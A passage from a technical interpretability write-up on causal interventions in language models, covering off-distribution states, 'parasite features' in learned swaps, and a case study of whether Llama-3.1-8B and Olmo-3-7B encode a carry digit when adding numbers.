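The diagonal swap produced the state (0, 0.5), but no subject in our example has a gender value of 0. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions commonly produce states unlike the model's natural ones. For instance, if natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They found measurable departures from natural states in a language model with Boundless DAS and two other intervention methods.

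A departure from natural states is harmless for many purposes if it lies in a direction that later layers ignore, but it can be misleading if it activates a normally inactive part of the network. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes to a state changes the answer as intended. But in one of the two cases, the new answer comes entirely from a neuron that is inactive for every natural state of either class.

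Adding a term to the DAS loss can keep altered states closer to natural ones. The term pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states that have the intended values of the variables. In the Alpaca price experiment, a small weight on this term reduced the departure from natural states without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, directions trained with this term alone also transferred better to classes they had not been trained on. Smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but do not rule them out.

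Parasite features are a difficult case for this test because the steering direction can be active on other inputs. In the gender network, take the linear map from the proof with $\lambda = 0.5$. Swapping from the woman into the man now gives

$$h' = (-1, -0.5) + 2\cdot(1, 0.5) = (1, 0.5)$$

which is exactly the state for "The women next to the counter". The swap in the other direction gives (−1, −1.5), which no subject produces. A researcher who examined only the swaps that change "is" to "are" would therefore find every altered state natural, although the network never uses gender to choose a verb.

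## The carry digit in addition: one failure, several explanations

A swap that seems to show that a subject's gender sets the number of its verb does little harm, because no researcher would propose that. The carry in addition is a more serious case because it is more plausible. Mueller and colleagues included it in their benchmark as a variable that a language model might use, and Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Yet most attempts to swap the carry have failed, and the one clear success looks spurious.

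### What copying the carry should do

With 27 + 64 = 91 as the base and 18 + 11 = 29 as the source, copying the carry should change it from 1 to 0 and give 81. Other quantities that the model might store predict different answers for the same pair:

| Copied from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 | Counterfactual label |
|---|---|
| Carry | 81 |
| First number | 18 + 64 = 82 |
| Second number | 27 + 11 = 38 |
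| Ones digits of both numbers | 28 + 61 = 89 |
| Whole sum | 29 |

An output of 81 rules out the other four rows. It does not show that the model uses a carry, because any edit that subtracts 10 from the answer also gives 81.

### Linear swaps work on some pairs

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the report on a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, lists these IIAs for the carry. The masks are learned and select which neurons, principal components or sparse-autoencoder features to swap.

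| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, average over layers | Llama-3.1-8B, best layer | Gemma-2-2B, average over layers | Gemma-2-2B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 35% | 45% | 29% | 35% |
| Mask over neurons | 47% | 58% | 33% | 43% |
| Mask over principal components | 37% | 56% | 32% | 44% |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 38% | 55% | 32% | 44% |
| DAS | 54% | 65% | 31% | 35% |
| DAS with a tanh step | 53% | 65% | – | – |

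Making no intervention should score about 25% on these pairs. If the best DAS subspace in Llama keeps that quarter correct, its 65% accuracy means it gets just over half of the other pairs right. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a failure of rotations to align the carry with the model. That description is fair for a model that almost never makes a mistake, but 65% is still well above the 25% expected without an intervention.

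At the best layer in Gemma, DAS scores 8 or 9 points lower than the masks. The masks over neurons and principal components swap linear subspaces, as DAS does, so either they swapped more dimensions than DAS was allowed to, or the DAS search missed a better solution.

One team entered two extensions of DAS in the competition. The first adds a small neural network with a tanh function to the search, and the second adds only the tanh. Both improved on DAS in other tasks. Average IIA for a city's country in Llama, for example, rose from 58% to 70%. For the carry, the tanh version scored no better than DAS, and the larger version has no score.

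According to the organisers, the larger method's nonlinear part operates only during training. If the tanh step also operates only then, the final swap is linear in both cases, and the gains on cities came from a better search for a linear subspace. The results would then be little evidence on whether the carry has a nonlinear code. The organisers also warn that expressive methods can find almost any variable, even one the model does not have, and ask for more controls.

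### A swap that can add any number

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues trained rank-1 swaps for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of prompts such as "The sum of 27 and 64 is", using 34,400 training pairs and 1,000 test items. Plain rotations did poorly, but adding an invertible linear map of two coordinates, as in the experiment on gender and verbs, raised accuracy to at least 96.6% at layer 20.

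The plot of that plane has the same parasitic form as the plot for gender and verb number. Prompts with and without a carry form two clusters along one diagonal, and the regions that raise or lower the answer by 10 lie along the other. Moving a prompt into either cluster leaves its answer unchanged. If the plane held a carry that later layers used, moving 27 + 64 into the no-carry cluster should give 81 instead of 91.

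Deleting the plane did not remove the carry from the calculation. Accuracy on addition was 98.8% after the deletion, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after deleting random planes. With random digits, 45% of additions have a carry, so a model that treated every carry as 0 would get only about 55% right.

Other components may have compensated for the deletion, or the deletion may have come too late. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that the sum is available at the last token after the MLP in layer 18 of the same model, although its prompts had the form "a+b=". A carry that the model had used at layer 18 could still be present at layer 20 without affecting the answer. Repeating the deletion at earlier layers, and scoring sums with and without a carry separately, would test this.

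As a control, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10. If the amount is 3, copying the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should turn 91 into 88, which is arithmetically wrong. Accuracy was at least 96.6% for every amount from 1 to 10, so the real rule scored at most 3.4 points higher than any of the false ones.

They take this as further evidence that the swap for 10 is parasitic. But a model with a genuine carry would also have a direction that separates its two values, and the search could link that direction to a change of 3 just as easily. The control therefore shows only that high accuracy with this map is no evidence for a carry, and the model may still have one. The plot and the deletion are better evidence against this plane.

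The experiment does show that the state at layer 20 contains more than the answer. If the digits are random, the carry can be guessed from the last digit of the sum with 75% accuracy. For instance, a sum that ends in 0 had a carry in nine cases out of ten. A swap that succeeds 96.6% of the time requires more information than the last digit provides, so the state must retain either the carry or something about the original digits.

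### The carry in written-out addition

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* looks for the carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model that can write out its working column by column. It compares the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning with the final one, which has also had preference training and reinforcement learning.

The swaps use four-digit additions in which the carry into the tens or hundreds column differs between base and source. Changing that carry should change only one digit of the answer. With Boundless DAS trained on 1,024 pairs, the best site for both checkpoints was at layer 7, just before the model computes the affected column.

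| Result | After fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions swapped, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Exact predicted answer, on 64 new pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

In the final model, the swap changed the target digit in only nine of the 64 pairs, but eight of those nine answers were exactly as predicted. In the fine-tuned checkpoint, the swap almost never changed the target digit, and in over a third of cases it made another digit wrong.

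Linear probes on the last token of the prompt recover carries with 71–74% accuracy, compared with 55–57% for always guessing the more common value. The paper treats this as evidence that the carry is decodable, but the probes may well be reading individual digits. If the digits are random, one of the two digits in a column is enough to guess its carry with 75% accuracy, since a 9 produces a carry nine times in ten and a 1 only one time in ten. The test problems were balanced by number of carries, so 75% is only a rough benchmark. Two thirds of the way through the written working, the probes' accuracy is only 57–61%.

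At layer 16 or 24, pushing the state along a probe's direction favoured the predicted answer no more than pushing it along random directions. As with the birth-year probe, the fitted direction may be mostly noise, because each probe has 4,096 weights and was trained on at most 192 problems.

The experimenter also replaced whole states, first screening 31 layer boundaries and spans of one, two and eight tokens on 16 problems. For the main test, the experimenter replaced the layer 27 states at the last eight tokens before the affected column. On 64 new pairs, this never produced the predicted answer, and it left all the other digits intact in 92% of cases. On 15 pairs taken from the model's own written working, similar replacements made the predicted digit slightly more likely, but the sample is too small to establish much.

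A further experiment prevented the model from attending to parts of its written working. Blocking the phrase that applies a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", changed the relevant digit about as often as blocking a random phrase. Blocking both that phrase and the preceding one, which works out the carry, disrupted the final model significantly more than blocking random pairs of phrases. This suggests the model can get the carry from more than one place in the text. The blocking also affected other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so it may have removed more than the carry.

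The paper lists several possible reasons why the swaps failed. For example, the representations may be nonlinear or distributed, the optimisation may have been poor, or the model may not use a carry at all. The results from Llama help to weigh these explanations.

### A nonlinear code

A nonlinear code cannot explain why the intervention failed in Olmo even when it replaced eight whole states. Either the states at those tokens and layers did not encode the carry, or the rest of the model did not use it.

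Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this remains possible for Llama, but the evidence is much weaker than it was for the small recurrent networks. Linear IIA is not near its floor, and nobody has published a curve over ranks or proposed a formula for how the model would encode a carry.

To test this explanation, we could start with pairs such as 27 + 64 and 20 + 61, which have the same tens digits and whose sums have the same final digit, but only the first has a carry. Replacing the whole state from the first with that from the second should turn 91 into 81, so a sweep over layers and tokens would show which sites hold information that could change the carry. At those sites, we would then use ordinary pairs to train linear subspaces at every rank and a small nonlinear map whose form we fixed in advance.

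Llama probably encodes the carry nonlinearly if accuracy stays near the floor for the linear subspaces and the map works on tens digits absent from its training data. If the map's accuracy rises only as its size increases, or is equally high on an untrained Llama, the map is probably computing the carry itself.

### Copies at several sites

This explanation is attractive because Olmo writes out its working. The digits, and often the carry itself, are in the text, so later layers can read them again after a swap. The failure of the eight-token patch and the results of blocking attention both fit this explanation.

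A next step is to replace more tokens, extending back from eight to the whole calculation of the preceding column, and to try random subsets of those tokens. If accuracy jumps once enough tokens change together, the carry is spread over several sites. If accuracy stays at zero even when all the written working has changed, the model may be recomputing the carry from the digits in the prompt, or may not use a separate carry at all.

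In Llama, several copies of the carry are less likely. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found subspaces at the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, that each encode one of the numbers to be added. Swapping one number there changes the answer to match. If the model had already computed the carry at an earlier token and used it later, the old carry would remain after the swap, and many answers would be off by 10.

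A sweep could still overturn this, but only if interventions on the carry fail at each site individually, even at full rank on the matched pairs, and succeed when we swap the second number's token and the last token together.

### An algorithm without a carry

Numbers can also be added as angles instead of by the school method. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama represents a number by its positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 27 lies at 252 degrees and 64 at 144 degrees. The angles add to 396 degrees, which is equivalent to 36 degrees, so the answer ends in 1.

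On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees. The numbers 27 and 64 lie at 97.2 and 230.4 degrees, and these angles add to 327.6 degrees, the position of 91. The tens digit comes from this circle and the ones digit from the smaller one. The calculation never checks whether 7 + 4 is at least 10.

If the model adds this way, it has no carry to swap, because its state holds the two numbers before the addition and their sum afterwards. Changing 91 to 81 would require turning the period-100 circle back by 36 degrees, the period-50 circle by 72 degrees and the period-20 circle by 180 degrees, while leaving the smaller circles unchanged. The source state for 18 + 11 contains the position of 29 on each circle, and copying any of these positions would not change 91 to 81.

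At layer 18, the model switches from representing the separate numbers to representing their whole sum, which fits this account. Twenty-eight neurons in that layer's MLP, about 0.2% of the total, fall into groups that each compute the sum for one period. Directions fitted to the circles in ordinary addition could also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. But this required enlarging the circles to ten times their normal size, which suggests that the model also uses other information.

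The account does not explain why the state at layer 20 separates sums with a carry from sums without one. The state might retain traces of the original digits, or the model might compute a carry alongside the circles. An intermediate IIA for the carry is compatible with either explanation, because a swap can work through such traces even if there is no carry variable.

A direct comparison would run the same sweep for every quantity in the table of predictions above, using pairs for which each quantity predicts a different answer. The hypothesis without a carry predicts that swapping each number works up to layer 18 and swapping the whole sum works after it, while swapping the carry never works reliably at any layer or rank. This hypothesis would be hard to defend if swapping the carry worked at some layer before the sum was complete and deleting the same subspace damaged only additions that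 need a carry.

### A failed search

The masks' lead over DAS in Gemma suggests that searches for the carry can fail. Conditions for a search were poor in Olmo, where a subspace with 2,102 of 4,096 dimensions has about 4.2 million free parameters, and the experimenter had only 1,024 training pairs and compared only three seeds.

IIA on the training pairs would show whether gradient descent failed to fit the examples it had seen, or fitted them without finding anything that works on new pairs. A sweep at fixed ranks, with more seeds and with each larger subspace starting from the best smaller one, would then show whether the low scores persist.

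This explanation is weaker for Llama. Two versions of the search reached the same 65% at their best layers, even though the tanh step had helped with cities. DAS also finds other quantities in the same model's additions. The best control would search for the first number and the carry at the same site, with the same ranks, training pairs and seeds. If the search found the number easily but the carry only partly, a weak search would be unlikely to explain the difference.

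An algorithm without a carry currently fits the Llama results best, but nobody has yet run the comparison that would test it against the school method. The same explanation need not apply to Olmo, because Olmo's written working often includes the carry and the model may read it from there.
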